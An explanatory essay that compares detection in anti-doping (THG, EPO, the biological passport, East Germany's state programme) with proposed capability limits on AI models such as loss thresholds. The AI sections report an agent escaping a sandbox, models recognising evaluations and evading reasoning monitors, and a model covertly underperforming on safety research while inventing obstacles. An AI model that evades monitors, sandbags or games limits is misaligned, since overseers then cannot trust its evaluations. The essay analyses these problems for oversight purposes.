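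Machine learning has so far made targeted screening faster but has not expanded the range of drugs it can detect. Park and Son (2026), in *Robust Chemometric Machine Learning Framework for Screening-Stage Triage in Antidoping Urine Analysis*, trained a model on results from a Korean doping laboratory. The model flagged all 56 known positives among 684 samples, but it had trained on four-fifths of those samples. It cut the estimated review time by more than 99.8%. Because the model receives measurements for only 148 listed compounds, it could not detect a new designer steroid like THG unless the drug happened to change one of those measurements.

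A targeted test detects only drugs that its developers have already seen. For any other drug, the chance that a test catches a user is close to zero, and testing more often does not raise it. USADA was carrying out nearly 6,500 tests a year when Graham called, and twice as many would still have missed THG. The detection lag for such a drug consists of the wait until testers get a sample and the time they then need to build a test. Money and skill can shorten the second part, which took less than four months for THG, but the first can last as long as everyone who has the drug keeps quiet about it.

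## EPO: a banned drug that had no test for a decade

The IOC banned erythropoietin (EPO) in 1990, but no laboratory could reliably detect it in an athlete's sample for another ten years. Testers already knew what EPO was and what it did, whereas they had never heard of THG until a coach sent them a used syringe.

EPO is a hormone that the kidneys make when the body is short of oxygen. It prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Researchers made a synthetic version in the late 1980s to treat anaemia, and rumours that endurance athletes were using it began soon afterwards. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, date the start of testing to 2000, while Wassong says a valid test became established only from 2001. Nobody recorded the first use in sport,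 but athletes probably used EPO for between ten and thirteen years before a test could detect it.

A test can identify a steroid such as THG by its distinctive chemical structure, but detecting EPO does not by itself show doping, because everyone produces the hormone. Synthetic EPO has the same chain of amino acids as natural EPO and differs mainly in the sugars that cells attach to the chain. These sugars slightly change the molecule's electric charge and apparent size. The tests therefore use an electric current to pull the EPO from a urine sample through a gel, and an analyst looks for a band where natural EPO would not appear.

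Tests can detect EPO for only days or weeks, but red blood cells live for about 120 days, so an athlete can compete with the extra cells after tests can no longer find the drug.

### The 50% limit

The International Cycling Union (UCI) had no test for EPO, so it set a limit on the drug's effect. From March 1997 it took blood from riders without warning on the morning of a race and measured their haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. Men above 50% and women above 47% could not start and had to stay out of competition for 15 days. Zorzoli, in *Blood Monitoring in Anti-Doping Setting*, the federation's own account, describes the checks as a way to protect riders' health as well as to fight doping. A high reading did not count as a doping violation, because some people have a high haematocrit naturally, and those riders could apply for a certificate that let them race.

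The limit forced some riders out of races. Marco Pantani had to leave the 1999 Giro d'Italia just before the finish, while he was leading. Average haematocrit in the peloton also fell in the years after 1997, so the limit probably curbed the most extreme doping.

But riders treated the 50% haematocrit limit as permission to dope up to it, according to Cyclingnews' *CIRC recommends retroactive testing, survey of doping*, which reports the findings of the Cycling Independent Reform Commission (CIRC), set up by the UCI to examine the sport's doping history. A rider with a natural haematocrit of 42% could go up to 50% and gain 19% more red cells in each litre of blood, while one who started at 48% could gain only 4%. Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Cycling Independent Reform Commission report opening the can of worms* also reports that riders with lower natural values benefited more. The rule therefore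 favoured riders for a trait that has nothing to do with talent or training.

### What French customs found in 1998

Shortly before the 1998 Tour de France, when the haematocrit limit had been in force for more than a year, French customs officers stopped a Festina team car. According to Wassong, the car was a physiotherapist's and held large quantities of steroids, amphetamines and EPO. Prosecutors then ordered searches of the team's hotels and vehicles. Festina had to leave the race, and the investigation exposed doping in other teams.

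Laboratories could not distinguish EPO from a natural hormone, so no urine test could have found it in those riders. The officers didn't need a test because the drug was easy to recognise in its packaging. They also had the power to search a car, which sports officials lacked.

### A short detection window

To find out how well the urine test works, Heuberger and colleagues gave 48 trained male cyclists weekly injections for eight weeks. Half received EPO, at an average of 6,000 units a week, and half a placebo. An accredited laboratory in Ghent analysed the urine without knowing which cyclists had taken the drug.

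The standard test for EPO caught 95% to 100% of the users between the third and sixth days after a dose, about half after seven days, 18% after twelve and none after thirteen. Exercise may have shortened the window further. Six cyclists who tested positive before a race up Mont Ventoux no longer tested positive after it, about eight hours later. The test was much better at protecting innocent athletes. A first screen wrongly flagged 4.3% of the samples from cyclists who had not taken EPO, but a second analysis cleared all of them.

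A simple calculation shows how much the detection window matters. Suppose that an athlete takes one dose a year, that testers come on ten random days, and that the test always works within a window of *w* days. Then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *w*/365)^10

The chance is about 3% with a one-day window, 18% with a one-week window and 58% with a 30-day window. To reach 58% with a one-day window, testers would have to visit the same athlete about 313 times a year.

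Athletes who dope more often are more likely to be caught, but their risk may still be modest. Hermann and Henneberg (2014), in *Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail*, estimated that 12 tests a year would catch about 33% of continuous dopers if doping were detectable for 48 hours. They estimated that catching all of them would take between 16 and 50 tests and cost about $25,000 per athlete.

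Athletes can also shorten the detection window by taking smaller doses or by injecting EPO into a vein instead of under the skin. If a dose clears overnight, the athlete runs little risk of being caught, because testers normally don't visit at night.

Zorzoli saw signs of such a change in the federation's blood data. Reticulocytes, or young red cells, increase while an athlete is taking EPO. When the athlete stops, or receives a blood transfusion, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. Between 2002 and 2003, the share of samples with very few reticulocytes (below 0.4% of red cells) rose from 2.5% to 9.3%, while the share with very many (above 2.5%) fell from 2.5% to 0.7%. Average haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, began to rise again. Zorzoli concluded that some riders were now taking smaller doses of EPO well before a race, and that others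 had gone back to transfusions, for which there was no test until August 2004. Even then, transfusions of an athlete's own stored blood remained undetectable.

One rider's record shows how hard EPO was to detect. During a stage race in July 2002, his reticulocytes fell from 2.3% to 0.28%. His haematocrit rose, although it normally drops by almost three percentage points over such a race. Testers targeted him, but several urine tests came back negative before one was positive almost a year later.

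### Lance Armstrong

Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005 and often pointed to the hundreds of tests he had passed. There was no urine test for EPO when he won his first title. After one was introduced, according to former teammates, he used small intravenous doses and transfusions of his own blood. He tested positive for a corticosteroid in 1999, but the UCI accepted a prescription that witnesses later said his team had backdated.

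The case against Armstrong depended on testimony from people who had doped alongside him. In 2010 Floyd Landis, a former teammate who had lost his own Tour title after a positive test, described the team's doping in e-mails to cycling officials. USADA then gathered sworn statements from 26 people, including 11 former teammates. It also obtained e-mails and records of more than $1 million in payments to Michele Ferrari, an Italian doctor whom it accused of running Armstrong's doping programme. Armstrong chose not to contest the charges in 2012. He lost his seven titles, received a lifetime ban, and confessed in a television interview the following January.

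The UCI had reasons to act much earlier. The commission found that the UCI had "defended" and "protected" Armstrong despite "strong reason to suspect" him, according to road.cc. The UCI had also let his team add to and redact a supposedly independent report on claims that his stored samples from 1999 contained EPO, according to Cyclingnews' *CIRC*. Better tests alone might not have been enough, because the body that received the results was protecting the sport's biggest star.

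### How the biological passport works

The biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008 and WADA adopted in 2009, widens the window by looking for the effects of doping instead of the drug. Its blood module relies mainly on haemoglobin concentration, the percentage of reticulocytes, and a score that combines the two:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocytes in %)

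An athlete with 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. If haemoglobin rises to 165 and reticulocytes drop to 0.25%, as can happen after a course of EPO, the score becomes 135. That is above the fixed limit of 133 that the UCI introduced for men in 2004.

The passport replaces such fixed limits with individual ones. It starts with the range for the general population and narrows it as the athlete's own results come in. After one result, *x*, the software estimates the athlete's personal average as

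*m* = (μ/*B* + *x*/*W*) / (1/*B* + 1/*W*)

Here μ is the population average, *B* is the variance between people, and *W* is the variance within one person over time. People differ from one another more than each person varies over time, so even one result moves the estimate strongly towards the athlete's own level.

*Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with an average haemoglobin of 148, a *B* of 57.15 and a *W* of 28.22. Before any test, the software accepts values from 124 to 172. If the first result is 134, the estimated personal average becomes 138.6 and the accepted range narrows to 121 to 156. A reading of 165 would then fall outside the range, although it would have passed as a first result.

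When a reading falls outside the range, a passport management unit reviews the profile, can recommend targeted urine or blood tests, and passes suspicious profiles to outside experts. The experts have to consider innocent explanations such as altitude training, dehydration or illness. If those explanations fail, the profile itself can serve as evidence of a doping violation. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 violations established in this way.

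### Small doses

The passport did well in Heuberger and colleagues' trial. Two specialists from a passport management unit reviewed the blood profiles of 47 of the cyclists without knowing who had taken EPO. Each judged the profiles of 21 of the 23 users suspicious or positive, a sensitivity of 91.3%. One also wrongly suspected a cyclist from the placebo group. Real testers would probably do worse, since they don't know when an athlete has taken a dose and can't time their samples to match.

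The doses in that trial were also conspicuously large, because the researchers aimed to raise haemoglobin concentration by 10% to 15%. Ashenden and colleagues instead tried to evade the passport. They gave ten men who did regular endurance training two small intravenous injections a week for up to 12 weeks. The dose began at 10 or 20 units per kilogram of body weight and rose to 30, or to 40 for three of the men at the end. Ashenden's team adjusted it based on the men's blood results, as a careful doper might.

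The total amount of haemoglobin in the men's bodies rose by about 10%, equivalent to a transfusion of at least two bags of blood. Their haemoglobin concentration, which the passport tracks, rose by only 6%. The software flagged none of them while they were taking EPO, though it flagged one man before his first injection.

These results may understate how well the passport works. The researchers took no samples after the injections stopped, when falling reticulocytes might have revealed the doping. They also relied on the software alone, without expert review of the profiles, and used a strict threshold of 99.9%. Two of the men came close to that threshold and would probably have exceeded the 99% threshold that laboratories now use to identify atypical values.

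Even smaller doses improve performance. *Microdoses of Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Enhance Time Trial Performance* (2023) describes a blinded trial with 24 men and 24 women. The EPO group took 9 units per kilogram three times a week for four weeks. For a 75-kilogram athlete, that is about a third of the average weekly dose in Heuberger's trial. The EPO group's average power in a time trial rose by 4.1%, while the placebo group did not improve.

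Defenders of the passport argue that it has at least reduced how much athletes can take. Riders told the commission that the passport made doping much harder. The commission heard that the gains from doping had fallen to perhaps 3–5%, from 10–15% ten years earlier, according to Cyclingnews' *CIRC suggests that doping has gone underground with micro-dosing and TUE abuse*. These figures come from testimony rather than measurement, but the lower range agrees well with the 4.1% in the trial, so the reduction is plausible. Still, 4% more power should save a rider over a minute on a 40-minute climb.

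The evidence that the passport made blood doping less common is weaker. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevalence of blood doping, estimated from blood values, was 18% at Daegu in 2011 and 15% at another major athletics event in 2013. Both events took place after the passport was introduced, and the difference between the estimates is small.

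New markers may help detect small doses of EPO. In *The use of RNA‐based 5'‐aminolevulinate synthase 2 biomarkers in dried blood spots*, Loria, Cox and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in the activity of a gene involved in making haemoglobin. They report that these changes improve detection of such doses and can be used to distinguish EPO use from exposure to low oxygen, which also prompts the body to make red cells.

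### Who gets caught now

The direct tests do catch some users. Chlebowska and colleagues report that laboratories ran 61,663 urine and 5,723 blood analyses for EPO and related drugs in 2024 and found 149 positive samples. In 2015, a little over half as many analyses produced 46 positives. The positive rate rose from about 13 to 22 per 10,000 analyses, which could reflect better tests, better targeting or more doping.

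In October 2026 the Ethiopian 1,500-metre runner Mosisa Siyoum received an eight-year ban after testing positive for EPO. The world marathon champion, Peres Jepchirchir, received a three-year ban in November after admitting she had used it, according to Carveth. More than 25 years after testing began, some top runners still consider EPO worth the risk.

### Why small violations survive

Riders could measure their own blood as easily as the UCI could, so they treated the haematocrit limit as a target. A rider who measured 46% knew how much room he had left. The passport's individual limits are harder to work out, but athletes can see their blood profiles in an online system and may use them to adjust their doses. Cyclingnews reports that the commission therefore recommended a delay before athletes see new results. A delay would not help against an athlete who pays for private blood tests.

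Monitoring effects has a different weakness, which would remain even if athletes never saw their results. Haemoglobin varies naturally, so the limits have to be wide enough to avoid flagging clean athletes. With the within-person variance in Ashenden's example and a long record of clean samples, the limits settle at about 14 grams per litre above and below the athlete's average. If doping raises that average by 15 grams, each sample has about a 60% chance of exceeding the upper limit. With a 5-gram increase, the chance is only 5%. The software also uses doped samples to update its limits, so when testers sample often, the limits can rise along with a gradual increase. An athlete who raises their haemoglobin slowly and by small amounts can therefore stay within the limits.

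## Limits on what AI models may be able to do

No law yet limits what an AI model may be able to do. The most prominent proposal for one came on 30 November 2026 from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI. They asked AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that both building AI and limiting it are meant to keep people in control of the future.

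### The proposal

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises two principles that Altman and Brockman set out. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

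Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says it fell behind this way in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

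OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage on common limits at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

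### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the ones that did. For a test text of *N* tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69.

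OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data so that models can't have memorised it. GPT-3.5 (2022) had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0.

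The differences look small, but recent models have covered them quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a trend that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges it has little test data. The post itself considers it unlikely but possible that the acceleration is an artefact.

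Pachocki argues for perplexity as a measure on the grounds that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, a single number can track general ability without anyone listing the abilities in advance. It would also reflect improvements in algorithms, which a cap on training compute misses.

### Kaplan's reply

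Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss covers only part of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. They then teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Loss describes the model after the first stage, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns in the second. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

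| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

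The scores come from a competitor's internal index, so their exact values should be read with some caution, but OpenAI's own data supports the general point. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit on pretraining loss would have missed most of that progress.

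Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, and this would cost almost nothing, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he suspects is more dangerous. A model trained this way can learn to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards, and says it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

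The companies' loss figures are also not comparable, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference, but every company would have to keep that text out of its training data.

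Kaplan proposes scoring the finished model's general ability, testing directly whether it can evade safety monitors, and measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than relying on a loss limit alone. He would also place outside auditors inside AI companies to check the numbers on models the public cannot use.

Pachocki returned to the subject in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI* (Faisal, 2026), he said that rival developers "must establish a stopping point" and that he fears an arms race most. The Rupture Brief's account of the interview includes no answer to Kaplan's objections. His objections to a limit based on perplexity alone are strong, but Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" from the start, so OpenAI could accept most of Kaplan's additions without giving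 up its proposal.

### Government access before release

The closest thing to a capability limit in force is the voluntary US framework for government access to new models. The executive order of June 2026 allows that access to begin up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

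The withdrawal shows that a government can act against a model quickly, whereas a doped athlete may keep Olympic medals for years. In deterrence theory's terms, the penalty can be severe and prompt. Developers know much less about what would trigger the penalty. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Keeping a threshold secret makes it hard for a developer to aim just below it, but it also prevents the developer from knowing whether it is complying and outsiders from knowing whether officials apply the same standard to everyone.

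Access before release also comes late, because a company can use its strongest model for its own research before the government's 30 days begin. The lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve belongs to a system that the company uses internally and has not released, and OpenAI's data also includes an internal model. If the danger lies in AI that speeds up AI research, which is the premise of Kaplan's third measure, a check tied to public release could miss it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. That would at least give evaluators time to work.

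### Abilities nobody thought to test

A capability evaluation tests only for the abilities its designers thought to include, much as steroid screening before 2003 covered only known steroids and missed THG. Pachocki expects abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he does not know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

OpenAI trained a model for long-running tasks and let a limited number of staff use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "novel failures" that existing evaluations had not captured. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

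These were failures of behaviour, so they do not prove that evaluations had missed a dangerous ability. But as with THG, the test came after someone had met the problem in use. The detection lag was probably much shorter, because OpenAI was running the model on its own systems and monitoring it. An outside inspector would have had to wait for OpenAI to report the failures, and a company under a binding limit would have less reason to report them.

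Perplexity partly avoids this problem because it responds to general improvement whether or not anyone has named the new ability, as a bioassay responds to a steroid with an unknown structure. But it can't show which ability has appeared. When OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Companies could agree not to train models below a loss of 0.70 and find that the ability they feared had already appeared at 0.72.

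Known abilities are also getting harder to evaluate. METR reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Abilities added after the test

A developer can make a model more capable after an evaluator has tested it. Suppose the limit were 140 on Anthropic's index. A model that scored 127, as GPT-4o did, would pass easily. If its developer then trained it further and raised its score by the gap between GPT-4o and o1, it would score 142.5 and break the limit. Measuring its pretraining loss again would not show the change.

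Further training is only one way to extend what a model can do. A model that can run programs or search the web can complete tasks it could not do alone, and many models do better when they have longer to reason. Customers can make some of these changes themselves. A one-time test therefore measures what a model can do with particular tools and a particular amount of time, and is less informative about the same model a few months later.

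Evidence of EPO use disappears within days, while the extra red blood cells remain. With an AI model, evaluators can look for an ability by testing the model itself. If further training made a model better at finding software flaws, an evaluator could still discover this a year later by testing the new version, provided that the developer had kept it. Evaluators would have to repeat the test after every substantial change, and the parties would have to agree on which changes are substantial.

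Kaplan's index would close the largest gap in the perplexity proposal, since evaluators would apply it to the finished model after reinforcement learning. It would not show what the model could do once a customer adds a new tool, because evaluators could test with the best tools available at the time but not with ones that nobody has built yet.

### A limit as a target

Cyclists with a haematocrit limit of 50% doped up to 50%. A developer not allowed to train a model below a loss of 0.70 would have a similar incentive to stop at 0.701 and look for other ways to improve the model. It would also have more room to improve than the cyclists did, because it could keep adding reinforcement learning after it reached the limit. In Kaplan's figures, models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points on the capability index.

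No company has yet worked under a limit on loss, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond. Even without one, they moved towards reinforcement learning because it produced better models. A limit would give them another reason to do so, which makes Kaplan's prediction plausible.

Using several measures would make evasion harder. If a developer held its model's loss at the limit and relied on reinforcement learning, the model's capability score would rise, and that score could have its own limit. Kaplan also suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the numbers. But a developer could game the capability score too, by training its model to do badly on the tasks in the index while leaving related abilities intact. Keeping the tasks secret or changing them often would make this harder.

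Regulators could also set the limit well short of the level they consider dangerous. Cycling officials could compare their haematocrit limit of 50% with the normal range in healthy people. Nobody has a comparable basis for choosing a limit on a model's loss, because the abilities that come with each level of loss become known only after a developer has reached it.

### Models that respond to being tested

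A urine sample has the same contents whether or not the athlete expected the test, but a model may recognise that someone is evaluating it and behave differently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its safety report on the model, called a system card, found more signs than before that the model knew when it was under evaluation. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of evaluation and training.

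A model that recognises a test may still do its best. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) gives evidence that models sometimes do less. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles on some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

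An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. For many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right.

The study shows that a model can do worse on one kind of task than on a matched one without disclosing it, as it would have to do to hide an ability. If a capability limit had been set at 13% on those tasks, whether GPT-6 Astra passed would have depended on how the evaluators described the work. The study does not show a model hiding a dangerous ability to get under a limit. The tasks were research work, and nothing in the results suggests that the model was trying to secure its own release.

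Low scores are hard to interpret when checking whether a model is within a capability limit. Completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have had too little time or the wrong tools, or may not have tried. A negative drug test likewise never proved that an athlete was clean, but the sample could not influence its own result, as a model can by not trying.

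Perplexity is probably less affected by this problem because it is calculated from the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to a fixed text, before the reinforcement learning during which OpenAI saw the gap grow. However, the developer can still manipulate it, and it does not reflect anything the model learns later. A test of the finished model measures those later abilities but gives the model more opportunity to affect its score.

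### What evaluators can do that drug testers cannot

AI evaluators have some powerful advantages over drug testers. They can run a model as often as they can afford to, without having to find it at home or wake it at night. Suppose that a model has a forbidden ability but reveals it in only one run in ten. A single run would miss it 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of *n* runs miss it is

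0.9^*n*

After 50 runs, that chance is about 0.5%.

The calculation fails if the runs are not independent. A model that detects that every run is a test, and underperforms each time, would pass all 50. Evaluators would then need tests that resemble ordinary use, or records of what the model does when people use it.

Evaluators can also copy the model and give each copy the same task in a different setting. OpenAI measured the gap in GPT-6 Astra this way, by changing how it presented matched tasks. Anti-doping officials have no equivalent, because they cannot test the same athlete on the same day both with and without warning. Evaluators can also train a copy further to find out whether a little practice brings out an ability that the original did not show.

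In principle, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test or is holding back. This is the weakest of the advantages because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board found, the methods are not yet good enough for verification. They may still give evaluators a reason to test a particular model more closely, as an odd blood profile gives anti-doping officials a reason to target an athlete for testing.

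Outsiders can use these advantages only if the developer gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it.

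Anthropic plans to go further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI itself performs. This would address the most obvious weakness in OpenAI's proposal, under which every company would score its own models on its own code. The arrangement would still depend on Anthropic's consent, because a company that ends a voluntary arrangement with its evaluators breaks no rule, whereas an athlete who refuses to give a sample commits a doping violation.

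## East Germany and Russia: doping run by the state

East Germany and, decades later, Russia had laboratories that could detect many of the drugs their athletes took, but both governments used the laboratories to keep those athletes from being caught. The laboratories that missed THG and EPO were trying to catch dopers but lacked a working test.

### State Plan 14.25

The German Democratic Republic (GDR), or East Germany, had 17 million people and a government that saw sport as one of the fastest and cheapest routes to international prestige. In *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes*, Franke and Berendonk (1997) used the state's secret papers to reconstruct how it pursued that prestige through doping. Werner Franke was a cell biologist, and his wife, Brigitte Berendonk, had been a discus finalist at the 1968 Olympics.

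From 1966, doctors and coaches gave male athletes Oral-Turinabol, an anabolic steroid made by the state-owned company Jenapharm. Women began taking it before the 1968 Games and benefited more than the men. One female shot-putter, who had already trained for almost 14 years, took two tablets a day for eleven weeks and added about two metres to her throws.

In 1974, officials announced steroid tests for the European Athletics Championships in Rome, which threatened East Germany's sporting success. On 23 October that year, a commission of the ruling party's Central Committee approved a nine-page plan that made doping part of normal training. The plan put the Sports Medical Service in charge of distributing the drugs and recording their use. It also called for research into new drugs and ways to avoid detection, and made the whole programme a state secret. The research programme became "State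 Plan Research Theme 14.25", a name later writers have used for the whole system.

East German doctors doped more than 2,000 athletes a year for international competition, as well as many juniors. Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes* puts the total number of athletes doped at about 15,000. Seven ministries took part, and the Stasi, the secret police, ran a network of more than 1,000 informants and collaborators in sport. By the mid-1980s, talented swimmers usually started on steroids at 14. Coaches called the tablets vitamins, watched adolescents swallow them, and forbade the athletes to tell their parents.

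The doctors also recorded the harm, including deepened voices, severe liver damage, twelve operations to remove breast tissue from men, and three deaths.

### Testing athletes before they travelled

In 1977 the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive at a competition in Helsinki. From then on, every East German athlete had to give a urine sample a few days before leaving for a competition with doping controls. Officials called this screening the *Ausreisekontrolle*, or departure control. The samples went to the Central Doping Control Laboratory in Kreischa, which the IOC had accredited. Its staff telephoned the results in code to sports officials and to Manfred Höppner, the deputy director of the Sports Medical Service. Athletes who failed stayed at home, and several prominent ones missed competitions at the last minute as a result.

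The system worked because foreign testers could rarely surprise an East German athlete. Wassong notes that Cold War politics often prevented testers from reaching athletes outside the Games, so most of the tests that mattered took place at competitions, whose dates everyone knew.

In 1982 the IOC introduced a test for testosterone, which the body also makes naturally. The test compared testosterone with epitestosterone, a related compound that does not improve performance, and treated a ratio above 6 as a sign of doping:

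T/E ratio = testosterone in urine / epitestosterone in urine

East German scientists knew how to evade the test before it came into use. They studied 241 athletes and found that the ratio fell below 6 again within three days of a small injection of one form of testosterone. Doctors then gave the last injection four or five days before a competition.

From 1983, Jenapharm also made injectable epitestosterone solely for the doping programme. Suppose an athlete's urine contains 60 units of testosterone and 5 of epitestosterone, a ratio of 12. An injection that raises the epitestosterone to 15 units lowers the ratio to 4 without changing the amount of testosterone.

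Officials used Kreischa's measurements to judge how much risk they could take. Shortly before the 1989 European Swimming Championships in Bonn, four of the country's best swimmers had ratios between 8.8 and 17. Officials were confident that all four would be well below 6 when they competed two or three days later.

If an athlete was still likely to fail, an official could tamper with the samples abroad. Höppner served for years on international doping control commissions. In March 1984 he told the Stasi that he would transport the urine samples from a weightlifting competition, and that he planned to break the seals on the way and replace the East Germans' urine. In April he reported that the swap had produced negative results.

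Franke and Berendonk found that none of the many East German athletes on steroids tested positive in international controls after Slupianek did, so one of the most heavily doped teams in the world looked clean by its test results.

### How the files came out

An athlete had exposed the programme while it was still running. She fled to the West after steroids deepened her voice and officials would not let her stop taking them. She brought some of her "vitamin pills", which a West German laboratory identified as Oral-Turinabol. The press reported her story widely, but the IOC and other sports authorities did not respond.

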